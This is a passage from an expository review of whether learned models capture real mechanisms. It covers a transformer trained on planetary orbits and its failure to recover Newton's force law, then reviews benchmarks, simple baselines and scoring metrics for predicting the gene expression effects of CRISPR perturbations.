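Vafa and colleagues then applied the probe to planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. The inputs were positions at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. The model explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on unseen systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it was.

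In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also tested a specific physical quantity, the gravitational force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r:

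F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

After fine-tuning on 1% of the force vectors along the orbits of our solar system, the model predicted the remaining vectors poorly. In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Symbolic regression did find Newton's formula in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state and copied from the two most similar training cases.

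That comparison favours the simple method, because it received the masses while the transformer received only positions. A planet's acceleration is G·m₁/r², which doesn't depend on its own mass, so a light planet and a heavier one can follow nearly the same orbit under different forces. The researchers included two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. These are enough to work out the missing factor, but the transformer had to infer it during fine-tuning.

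Unknown masses can't explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses. The predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

### Does fine-tuning hide what the model knew?

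Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result may reflect damage done by the test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained a linear readout, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. They report correlations above 0.90 when recovering physical quantities, including the inverse-square law, under conditions outside the training range, while tests that adapt the network can reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In the orbit model, fine-tuning had discarded information about speed and distance, and the model had come to rely on constants such as mass.

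Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In the same paper's simulation of turbulent gas, full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.81, close to the 0.83 from the best unchanged network. In a supernova simulation, fine-tuning erred in the other direction, reaching high accuracy even though the original network had failed to learn the dynamics.

The two methods also measure different things. A readout shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) intervened on conserved quantities inside networks that predict motion, and found that whether a network uses such a quantity depends on its training objective. The inductive bias probe tests whether a model applies the right state when adapted to a new task. If fine-tuning destroys useful information, that is a problem for anyone who plans to fine-tune the model, but it doesn't show that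 the model lacked the information before fine-tuning.

### Training choices that change the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how the orbit model represents space. Each of the 7,000 coordinate bins starts with an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the published model, a linear readout of the learned vectors explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit turned into a fuzzy cloud. This makes it hard to calculate distance, and therefore force.

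They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so the model learned to handle its own small errors. With these changes, the amount of history determined what the network represented. The table gives the approximate share of variation (R²) that linear readouts explained.

| Positions available to the model | Gravitational force | Shape of the elliptical orbit |
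|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Last 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the model is given a long history of positions, it seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue along it. When it is given only two positions, it represents the force, as in Newton's theory. The ellipse-fitting model predicted distant positions better, so choosing a model by its forecasts would have favoured the one that represented force less precisely.

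The two-position model works partly because every star in these simulations had the same mass. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's location and approximate velocity, but not how strongly the star pulls, so a model for stars of different masses would need at least a third position. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but their evidence comes from readouts and forecasts of ordinary orbits, not from tests with a changed star.

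Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the coordinate bins but gave some models extra training objectives, such as predicting angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the forecasts even though the model didn't use its angular-momentum prediction when generating positions. To test force predictions, they fine-tuned each model on 25 force values per orbit, then changed the star's mass or the orbit's elongation without further training. In some models, an objective that linked a planet's movement to changes in the network's internal state improved predictions of the force's direction under these new conditions. A more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not guarantee better long forecasts.

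## Predicting the effects of untested gene perturbations

No known law predicts the behavior of a living cell as Newton's law predicts orbits, so the ground truth for testing a cell model has to come from experiments. Biologists have run so many of these experiments that the results are now the largest body of real interventions on which researchers test generative models.

### How a perturbation screen works

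A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA. Counting the RNA copies gives the cell's expression profile, a list with one number per gene for how active that gene is. In a single-cell perturbation screen, biologists take a large pool of cells and add a library of CRISPR molecules, each targeting a particular gene. One version, CRISPR interference, lowers the target gene's activity, and another, CRISPR activation, raises it. Cells receive perturbations largely at random. The biologists then sequence each cell's RNA separately.

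Because sequencing destroys the cell, as Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) note in *OCCAM*, researchers compare the perturbed cells with separate control cells, whose CRISPR molecules have no target:

effect = average profile of perturbed cells − average profile of control cells

The profiles are on a logarithmic scale. Most tests score only this average effect.

The measured effect of a perturbation depends on the control cells used for comparison. *TxPert* (Wenkel, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that control cells from different batches had noticeably different profiles, and that in every dataset used, some perturbations were more common in some batches than in others. Comparing all cells with one overall control average can therefore let a model score well by predicting differences between batches, so Wenkel, Tu and colleagues used controls from the same batch. *Simple controls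 exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a popular version of the dataset by Adamson and colleagues listed some perturbed cells as controls.

A widely used screen by Norman and colleagues activated about 100 genes in leukaemia cells. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2023) reports that the screen measured only 131 of the 5,151 possible pairs of 102 such genes.

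### Three kinds of withheld condition

Wenkel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing, such as K562, from a leukaemia, or RPE1, from the retina.

| Withheld condition | What the training data contain | A simple predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A new pair of genes | Each gene perturbed alone | Add the two measured effects |
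| A gene never perturbed | Other genes perturbed in the same cell line | Use the average effect of all training perturbations |
| A cell line never seen | The same gene perturbed in other cell lines | Copy the effect from the other lines |

If perturbations act as additive shifts in latent space, as von Kügelgen and colleagues assume, the training data determine the effect of any new pair of previously perturbed genes. They determine the effect of perturbing a new gene only if some description of that gene relates it to the ones already perturbed. Predicting effects in a new cell line requires assuming either that the relevant mechanisms work the same way there or that their differences can be inferred from untreated cells.

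Many tests described as involving new cell lines are easier than the kind in the last row. Their training data include perturbations of the same gene in other lines and of other genes in the target line, so only the combination is missing.

### How the models make their predictions

Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, summarise the main approaches:

- CPA compresses a cell's profile into a latent state, adds a learned vector for the perturbation and decodes the result. It can add the vectors of two familiar genes, but it has no vector for a gene that was absent from training.
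- GEARS uses a graph that links related genes. A neural network passes information along the links, so a gene that nobody has perturbed can borrow from its neighbours.
- scGPT is a transformer that its developers pretrained on the profiles of millions of cells and then fine-tuned on perturbation data. Pretraining is supposed to teach it which genes are related.
- State is a transformer trained on perturbations in many kinds of cell, with the aim of transferring effects to new ones.

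When Roohani and colleagues introduced GEARS, they reported that its errors for single genes absent from training were 30–50% lower than those from CPA, from a method based on an inferred network of gene regulation, and from assuming that nothing changes. For pairs in which neither gene had been perturbed in training, the improvement was 53%. Later studies that added stronger simple predictors reached different conclusions.

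### The additive rule

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested GEARS, CPA and five foundation models (large models pretrained on general cell data): scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The last three were not designed to predict perturbation effects, so the researchers added a linear decoder to each.

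The researchers used data from Norman and colleagues on 100 genes activated individually and 124 pairs activated together. They trained the models on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs. They measured the distance between the predicted and observed expression profiles over the 1,000 genes most highly expressed in control cells.

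One baseline, "no change", always returns the control profile. The other is the additive rule:

prediction for A and B = profile with A + profile with B − control profile

Suppose a gene's expression averages 2.0 in control cells, 2.5 when A is active and 2.3 when B is active. The additive rule predicts 2.5 + 2.3 − 2.0 = 2.8 when both are active. On a logarithmic scale, adding changes means multiplying ratios, so if A doubles the gene's RNA and B triples it, the rule predicts six times as much. The rule needs no training, so it doesn't use the 62 training pairs.

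Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule. The result was the same with other scores and other selections of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes it less likely that the models did worse because the researchers ran them badly. The developers of CPA sent a correction, but it made the predictions worse, so the researchers kept the original version.

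### Finding the exceptions

The additive rule fails when genes interact. Roohani and colleagues give the example of two genes that each slow a cell's growth slightly when perturbed alone but kill the cell when perturbed together. Such pairs are valuable for designing combination therapies, but adding up single effects cannot identify them.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues defined an interaction as a difference from the additive prediction that is too large to attribute to the ordinary spread of the data. If A and B push a measured gene in the same direction, there are three possibilities. With the numbers above, and assuming the differences are large enough to count:

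- 2.4 would be buffering, because the combined effect is smaller than the sum;
- 3.3 would be synergistic, because it is larger than the sum;
- 1.8 would be opposite, because expression falls although A and B each raise it.

The 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes gave 124,000 values to test for interactions. The researchers found interactions in 5,035 of them, about 4%, at a threshold where they expected 5% of the findings to be false. Buffering accounted for 2.3% of all values and synergy for 0.6%, and there were no opposite effects. In the remaining interactions, A and B had pushed the measured gene in different directions.

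To test whether the models could find these interactions, the researchers calculated how far each prediction was from the additive one. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they counted it as a predicted interaction. They varied the threshold and recorded the share of real interactions found and the share of predicted interactions that were false. They could not test the additive rule this way because it never predicts an interaction.

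No model did better than the "no change" baseline. This baseline contains no information about interactions, but its distance from the additive prediction equals the size of the two effects added together. In the example, it predicts 2.0, which is 0.8 below the additive prediction. It therefore flags the genes with the largest combined effects, which have the most room for buffering. To beat it, a model needs information beyond the size of the combined effects.

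The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and when they did, they were rarely right. One reason is that many of their predictions hardly changed with the perturbation, and a model that underestimates every effect will appear to predict buffering everywhere. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same expression whatever the perturbation, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements.

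Roohani and colleagues reported that GEARS was over 40% more precise than earlier methods at finding four of five types of interacting gene pair. They scored each pair as a whole, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored each measured gene, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But the later result shows that GEARS was no more useful than the "no change" baseline for predicting which genes would depart from the sum of the two single-perturbation effects.

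### New pairs since 2025

Some newer models beat the additive rule on average. The studies mostly report two scores, though researchers disagree about their merits. The first is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes across genes, where 1 is perfect. The second, the identification score, measures how highly the right perturbation ranks when all the measured responses are ordered by similarity to the prediction, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

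TxPert, a network that draws on several graphs of gene relationships, had a higher correlation than the additive rule on pairs whose genes it had seen perturbed individually. OCCAM is a simpler network that learns only from single perturbations. To predict a pair, it applies the two perturbations in both orders and averages the results. On 111 withheld pairs from the Norman data, its correlation was 0.853, compared with 0.833 for the additive rule, and its average error in expression levels was 16% lower. The additive rule still had the best identification score.

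Bendidi and colleagues also compared the 36 pairs that were closest to additive with the 36 that were furthest from it. OCCAM's lead in correlation was 0.013 on the first group and 0.026 on the second. The first group has little interaction to predict, so the lead there can't come from predicting interactions. It may come from noise, because the additive rule combines the measurement errors of two experiments, while a network trained on many experiments can smooth them out. The larger lead on the second group could reflect some ability to predict interactions. But choosing pairs that fit the additive prediction badly favours those where noise in the single measurements had spoiled that prediction.

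In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present PerturbedVAE, which uses one set of latent variables for what a perturbation changes and another for what it leaves alone, with a causal graph over the first set. Trained only on single perturbations, it predicted the effects of pairs better than State, three other foundation models and several standard statistical methods. In a direct comparison with the additive rule, its error was slightly higher (0.449 against 0.442), but it explained a larger share of the variation in single cells. They conclude that many of the combined effects in these data are roughly additive.

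*Beyond Independent Genes* (Ruan, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for scBIG, which groups genes into modules and uses a flow model. On new pairs of familiar genes, scBIG's correlation was 0.850, compared with 0.789 for the best of the other deep models. The main comparison includes linear models but not the sum of the single-gene effects, which is the hardest simple predictor to beat on this test, so it doesn't show whether scBIG would outperform that sum.

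About 96% of the values follow the additive rule, so a good average score is weak evidence that a model has learned a mechanism, as with Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues' simulated bacterial network, though it is still useful to a laboratory that wants forecasts. Correctly predicting which values depart from the sum, and in which direction, would be stronger evidence. Repeating the interaction test on TxPert, OCCAM and scBIG, with "no change" as the baseline, would be far more informative than a small improvement in overall correlation.

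### Genes that nobody has perturbed

For single genes absent from training, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three CRISPR interference datasets, two from K562 and one from RPE1. Their simplest baseline was the training mean, which predicts the same profile for every gene. They also built a linear model:

expression of gene g after perturbing gene p = training mean for g + G_g · W · P_p

G_g is a list of ten numbers that describes how gene g behaves in the training data, P_p is a similar list for the perturbed gene p, and W is a table of weights fitted to the training perturbations. The perturbed gene is also one of the measured genes, so the model can use that gene's G list as its P list, even if nobody has perturbed the gene before.

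None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. When the linear model used the gene descriptions that scGPT and GEARS had learned, it did as well as or better than the original models, so their complicated decoders did not improve the predictions. Descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation helped the linear model beat the training mean, but it did not consistently beat the version that used only the training data.

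The approach that consistently beat all the others took its P lists from perturbations in another cell line, for example from RPE1 when predicting K562. The gain was larger for genes that behave similarly in the two lines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues conclude that pretraining on perturbation data helps, but pretraining on general cell data helps very little. Using the other line's data also makes the test easier, because the gene has already been perturbed there.

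The training mean is hard to beat because cells respond similarly to many different perturbations. Wenkel and colleagues found that the average response turns up genes involved in recycling the cell's contents and turns down genes for cell division and metabolism, which looks like a general reaction to stress. The response was similar across datasets and cell lines, and strongest for genes that the cell needs to survive. Wong and colleagues found that, across three datasets, the training mean's correlation was on average 0.07 higher than that of GEARS and 0.10 higher than that of scGPT. The differences were not statistically significant when only the 20 genes that changed most were compared.

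By 2026, models that use a graph of gene relationships had moved well ahead of those that don't. Piao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction*, compared their model, ADAPERT, with earlier ones on genes absent from training:

| Model | Uses a gene graph | K562: correlation | K562: identification | RPE1: correlation | RPE1: identification |
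|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | No | 0.288 | 0.503 | 0.486 | 0.503 |
| State | No | 0.247 | 0.506 | 0.583 | 0.520 |
| GEARS | Yes | 0.298 | 0.529 | 0.396 | 0.524 |
| TxPert | Yes | 0.580 | 0.665 | 0.655 | 0.618 |
| ADAPERT | Yes | 0.619 | 0.711 | 0.674 | 0.663 |

Another graph-based model, MorPH, had the best identification score on RPE1, at 0.688.

The usual training objective penalises the squared error over all genes, but often only 1–10% of the measured genes respond strongly to a perturbation. The others dominate the total error, so a network can lower it by predicting small, similar changes for every perturbation. To try to prevent this, ADAPERT uses a written description of each perturbed gene to select a small part of the graph, and treats responding and unresponsive genes differently during training.

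The comparison has no training-mean baseline, so the correlations are hard to interpret. The identification scores are easier to interpret, because a predictor that gives the same answer for every gene scores 0.5. CPA and State score barely above that, as expected of models with no information relating a new gene to familiar ones. This result doesn't count against using State to transfer known effects between cell types. TxPert and ADAPERT clearly make gene-specific predictions.

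Wenkel and colleagues also compared TxPert with simple predictors. In all four cell lines tested, TxPert had a higher correlation than the simple baseline, and GEARS had a lower one. In K562 and Jurkat, a line of immune cells, TxPert's correlation came close to the agreement between two halves of the experimental data. scBIG had a correlation of 0.651 on withheld single genes, compared with 0.607 for the best linear model. On pairs in which neither gene had been perturbed in training, the correlations were 0.803 and 0.735, although the linear model had a slightly lower squared error.

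These results are good evidence that deep models can now beat the training mean on new genes, but weaker evidence that they can infer what an unfamiliar gene does. Two of the four graphs in TxPert's best version for this test are private maps that the company Recursion derived from its own perturbation screens, so a gene withheld from the training set may have been perturbed in those screens. Public graphs and written descriptions also summarise earlier experiments. Using such knowledge is legitimate, but predictions are likely to be worse for genes that biologists have hardly studied. Roohani and colleagues found this limitation in GEARS, which was less accurate for genes with few connections in its graph.

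### New combinations of gene and cell line

Bendidi and colleagues trained OCCAM on interference screens in RPE1, Jurkat and HepG2, a liver cell line. They withheld 611 gene perturbations in HepG2 but kept perturbations of the same genes in at least one of the other lines. They also retrained TxPert, State and two other deep models for the same test. OCCAM's correlation was 0.400, compared with 0.344 for TxPert and 0.233 for copying the gene's effect from the other lines. OCCAM also identified perturbations best, scoring 0.761 against 0.668 for State, the runner-up.

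Copying is a rather weak opponent here. It ignores everything the training data contain about how HepG2 responds to other perturbations, which the deep models can use. Sharma and Zelezniak developed a linear method, BiPert, that uses both sources. It gives each perturbation a short code, shared by all cell lines, and gives each line its own weights for turning codes into changes in expression:

effect of perturbation p in line ℓ = V_ℓ · U_p

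For example, suppose a knockdown has the code (2, 1), and a gene in the new line has the weights 0.3 and −0.1. The predicted change is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The codes come from the lines with complete data, and the weights from the perturbations already measured in the new line.

In a benchmark with four cell lines, Sharma and Zelezniak treated each line in turn as the new one and withheld a fifth of its knockdowns. BiPert's correlation averaged 0.47, compared with 0.38 for COMPASS-X, an earlier linear method that allows the lines to differ in only one direction of response. BiPert also beat State. TabICL, a pretrained network, reached 0.48, but it used six sets of background information about the genes, while BiPert used only expression data. On a harder pair of cell lines, BiPert scored 0.25 and TabICL 0.24.

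Deep models clearly beat copying when only the combination is new, but a well-designed linear model is competitive with some of them. OCCAM and BiPert have different test sets and scoring procedures, so comparing their correlations doesn't show which is better.

BiPert also needs data from the new line, and its accuracy depends on how much there is. The table shows the average correlation over the four lines. BiPert-FS, a version for small samples, starts from the average effect in the other lines and learns a limited correction.

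| Knockdowns measured in the new line | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect in the other lines | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| BiPert | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| BiPert-FS | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.366 |

Pooling more experiments can also help. Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues (2025), in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, trained one network on many genetic and drug experiments and found that its predictions improved as they added data. But the network learns a separate description of each experimental context, so it can't make predictions for contexts absent from training.

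### Cell lines absent from training

The hardest test provides no perturbation data from the target cell line. Wenkel and colleagues trained TxPert on perturbations in three cell lines and predicted their effects in the fourth, holding out a different line each time. It beat the simple baseline in all four cases. The training data did include untreated control cells from the held-out line.

OCCAM's results were less favourable to deep models. Bendidi and colleagues applied the models trained on RPE1, Jurkat and HepG2 to K562 and to H1, an embryonic stem cell line. The H1 data came from a prediction contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge. OCCAM had the highest correlation of the five deep models on both lines, but copying the gene's effect from the training lines gave a higher correlation. On identification, OCCAM scored higher than copying, with 0.749 against 0.709 on K562 and 0.644 against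 0.569 on H1. It therefore captured some differences between perturbations that copying missed, but predicted the overall pattern of change less accurately.

Predictions of actual expression levels were poor on H1. The deep models' average errors ranged from 0.142 to 0.200, compared with 0.014 for always predicting the average control cell. OCCAM's correlation for the same 80 genes also fell from 0.203 on K562 to 0.107 on H1. The H1 data came from a different cell type and a different measurement procedure, so the comparison can't separate biological causes of the failure from technical ones.

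The similarity between the training data and the new cells also matters in the reverse task, in which a model predicts which gene was perturbed from the cells' profiles. Sharma and Zelezniak compared a linear method with a deep network, ExPert, on 1,157 candidate genes. In new cell lines, the linear method placed the right gene among its top ten in 54% of cases and ExPert in 43%. When the training data contained immune cells from the same donor under another condition, ExPert was right in 75% of cases and the linear method in 44%.

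## Scores, simple baselines and noise ceilings

On cell lines absent from its training data, OCCAM had a lower correlation than a baseline that copies known effects, but a higher identification score. Whether a model beats a baseline can therefore depend on which score is used. Both scores are calculated from formulas, unlike plausibility ratings of generated videos, which are opinions, but each score misses some kinds of error.

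### Four ways to compare a prediction with an experiment

Let c be the average expression profile of control cells, m the measured average after a perturbation, and m̂ the predicted one. The simplest score is the mean squared error:

error = average over genes of (m̂ − m)²

Some studies use absolute differences instead of squared ones. Both weight every gene equally, even though *Needles in the Haystack* points out that an average prediction is right for the vast majority of genes and wrong for the few that matter.

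Correlation compares the predicted and measured changes from the control profile:

correlation = r(m̂ − c, m − c)

Here r is Pearson's correlation across genes. It measures whether a model raises and lowers the right genes in the right proportions, but not whether the changes are the right size, because doubling every predicted change leaves r the same. r also depends on the choice of c.

The identification score, which many researchers call discrimination, tests whether a prediction is nearer to its own target than to the others:

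identification = share of other perturbations q for which distance(m̂, m) < distance(m̂, m_q)

The score doesn't depend on how far the prediction is from its target, as long as the other targets are further away. Scoring well is also easier when the test perturbations are very different from each other.

All three scores share a limitation that Palla describes in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*: they use only averages over cells. The energy distance compares whole distributions:

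energy distance = 2 · average ‖X − Y‖ − average ‖X − X′‖ − average ‖Y − Y′‖

The energy distance is 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|, where X and X′ are independent generated cells and Y and Y′ are independent measured ones. Suppose half of the real cells don't respond to a drug and have a value of 0 for some gene, while the other half respond and have a value of 4. A model that gives every cell a value of 2 has a mean error of zero, but its energy distance is 2 × 2 − 0 − 2 = 2, which shows that the distribution is wrong. However, a model that predicts no effect from the perturbation will still have a small energy distance if the real effect is small and cells naturally vary a lot.

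### Four genes and three perturbations

The table shows how three perturbations, A, B and C, change the expression of four genes relative to control cells.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | −3 | −4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

One predictor always returns the average, (4, 2, −2, −4). Another adds the effect specific to each perturbation to that average, but at three times its true size. For perturbation A, the specific effect is (1, −1, 0, 0), so the second predictor returns (7, −1, −2, −4).

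| Score | Always the average | Specific part tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correlation for A, B and C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.86 |
| Identification | 0.5 | 1 |

The average scores better on error and correlation, even though it is equally far from all three targets and so can't be used to distinguish them. Its identification score counts ties as half. The other predictor identifies every perturbation but gets the sizes wrong.

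The same reversal occurs with real data. *PerturBench* (Wu, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predict drug effects in cell lines where those drugs were absent from training. One network was given the cell line but not the name of the drug. Its root-mean-square error was 0.023, better than the 0.030 of a linear model that was given the drug's name. But on a version of the identification score where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the network scored 0.50 and the linear model 0.27.

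### Systema: removing the shared effect

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the reported success in predicting gene perturbations comes from such a shared effect. They used ten datasets from six sources, covering five cell lines and three experimental technologies. They withheld a quarter of the perturbations in each dataset, trained CPA, GEARS and scGPT on the rest, and repeated this with three splits.

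They compared the models with two baselines. The perturbed mean is a training mean over all perturbed cells. For a pair of genes, the matching mean is:

prediction for X and Y = ½ · (profile with X + profile with Y)

If one of the genes was absent from training, the perturbed mean takes its place. When both genes were in the training data, the matching mean predicts exactly half the change from control that the additive rule predicts. Correlation ignores the size of the change, so the two rules get identical correlations, though at most one of them can predict the size correctly.

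With control cells as the reference, the perturbed mean had a higher correlation on new single genes than any of the three models in all ten datasets. When Viñas Torné and colleagues scored only the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT did best on the three datasets from one source, and the perturbed mean was as good or better on the others. For pairs in which both genes were new, the matching mean had an 11% higher correlation than GEARS, the best of the models.

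The cosine similarity between each perturbation's change and the average change measures the shared effect. It is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.76 in the Adamson data, 0.50 in the Norman data and 0.32 in a large K562 screen. Across the ten datasets, the correlation scores of GEARS and scGPT closely tracked this average (correlations of 0.95 and 0.91).

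Part of the shared effect comes from the choice of genes. The Adamson and Norman screens targeted genes with related functions, so their perturbations have similar effects. Another part comes from the general reaction to stress that Wenkel and colleagues found. In RPE1 cells, 46% of perturbed cells were in the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells, probably because many perturbations damage chromosomes and the damaged cells stop dividing. When the researchers discarded perturbed cells until both groups had similar proportions of cells in each phase, the models' correlations fell significantly.

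They then measured changes from the average of the training perturbations instead of from control cells. In the four-gene example, this leaves (1, −1, 0, 0) for A, and a model that always predicts the average predicts no change. On the real data, all methods now had low correlations on new single genes, with scGPT slightly ahead of the others, including the perturbed mean. On pairs with two unfamiliar genes, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative correlations. On pairs with at least one familiar gene, the matching mean was still among the best.

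The identification scores were also disappointing, with the models barely beating the perturbed mean on average. scGPT did best overall and was especially accurate for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. It could also partly predict which unfamiliar perturbations would destabilise the chromosomes, with a score of 0.73 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Systema shows convincingly that a prediction can correlate highly with the change from control even if it contains nothing specific to the perturbed gene. But the effect shared across perturbations is partly real biology, and a laboratory that wants to know whether a perturbation will stress its cells needs a prediction of that effect too. Systema's new reference also makes weak perturbations harder to score, since a few cells can reverse the direction of a small difference. The simple baselines had also matched the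 models on root-mean-square error, which doesn't depend on the reference.

### Did bad scores hide good models?

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, agree that the shared effect inflates correlations, but argue that the usual scores also fail to reward models that learn effects specific to individual perturbations. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the average of all perturbed cells correlated more strongly with individual perturbations as the gap between control and perturbed cells grew. The correlation also rose and fell with the gap when they varied it in two real datasets.

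They propose a weighted error:

weighted error = sum over genes of w · (m̂ − m)²

The weights w add up to 1 and are largest for genes whose expression under this perturbation differs most clearly from that in all other perturbed cells. They also define a weighted R², in which Δ is the measured change from the average perturbed cell, Δ̂ is the predicted change and Δ̄ is the weighted average of Δ over genes:

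weighted R² = 1 − [sum of w · (Δ̂ − Δ)²] / [sum of w · (Δ − Δ̄)²]

A perfect prediction has a weighted R² of 1, while always predicting the average cannot score above 0. In the four-gene example, if all genes are equally noisy, the weights for A are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The average then scores 0, and the predictor that triples the specific part scores −3. Weighted R² therefore penalises exaggeration, which does not affect identification. But genes 3 and 4 have zero weight for A, so a model could predict anything for them without changing its score.

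Mejia and colleagues check a score before using it by applying it to predictors whose ranking they already know. The negative controls are the average control cell and the average perturbed cell. The positive control, which they call a technical duplicate, uses half of the cells that received a perturbation to predict the other half. A good score should rank the duplicate first. On a large interference screen with only 32 cells in each half, ordinary squared error ranked it last, because the negative controls average many cells and so contain much less noise. The weighted scores restored the expected order.

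They also retrained GEARS to minimize the weighted error. Its median weighted R² on new pairs of familiar genes rose from −0.068 to 0.555, not far from the duplicate's. Training on a score should improve it, but GEARS also improved on an unweighted correlation over the genes specific to each perturbation. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar genes, where GEARS beat the average only for the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes. The comparison on pairs doesn't include the additive rule, so it doesn't show that GEARS learned how genes interact.

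A larger follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, applied positive and negative controls to 13 scores on 14 datasets. It found that squared error and control-referenced correlation were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based scores were consistently better calibrated. On the well-calibrated scores, deep models beat the control profile, the average and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that changing the score also reverses the ranking of models for drugs whose chemistry was absent from training.

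Deep networks don't always do better on a broader set of scores, however. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) predicted how unfamiliar cell types and species respond to a familiar treatment. Their method shifts and rescales real control cells by amounts based on the responses of other groups. Over four datasets, it was significantly better than scGen, an established deep model, on eight of nine scores, including the energy distance, and tied on the ninth.

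One of their scores was useless for ranking methods on these data because even near-perfect predictions fail it. The score comes from a classifier trained to tell generated cells from real ones, where 0.5 means it can't and 1 means it always can. Every method scored close to 1, and so did random cells drawn from a normal distribution with the correct mean and covariance (0.998). About 95% of the measurements are exactly zero, which a normal distribution doesn't reproduce.

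Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) write in their review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, that "the jury is still out" on the scores that favour deep models. The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The calibrated scores are good evidence that some deep models learn more than the average effect. The earlier comparison with linear models also used a baseline that is harder to beat, the additive rule, and there is much less evidence that deep models beat it.

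### What a noise ceiling measures

Even a perfect prediction can't match a noisy experiment exactly. To estimate how much of a model's error is due to noise, researchers repeat the experiment or split its cells into random halves. In their test on HepG2 liver cells, Bendidi and colleagues used one half as the ground truth and compared both the other half and the models' predictions with it. The last column gives the share of significantly changed genes that each predictor recovered.

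| Predictor | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Identification | Changed genes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCCAM | 0.400 | 0.0269 | 0.761 | 8.6% |
| TxPert | 0.344 | 0.0228 | 0.666 | 5.6% |
| State | 0.249 | 0.0277 | 0.668 | 8.9% |
| No change | 0.002 | 0.0231 | 0.501 | 0.8% |
| Other half of the cells | 0.372 | 0.0257 | 0.782 | 19.4% |

Each of the three deep models is the best of them on at least one score. OCCAM's correlation is also higher than that of the other half of the cells, which seems impossible if that half sets the ceiling. The explanation is that both halves are noisy. Let S be the variance of the real changes across genes and N the variance of the noise in each half. Then:

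correlation between the two halves = S / (S + N)

correlation of a noise-free prediction with one half = √(S / (S + N))

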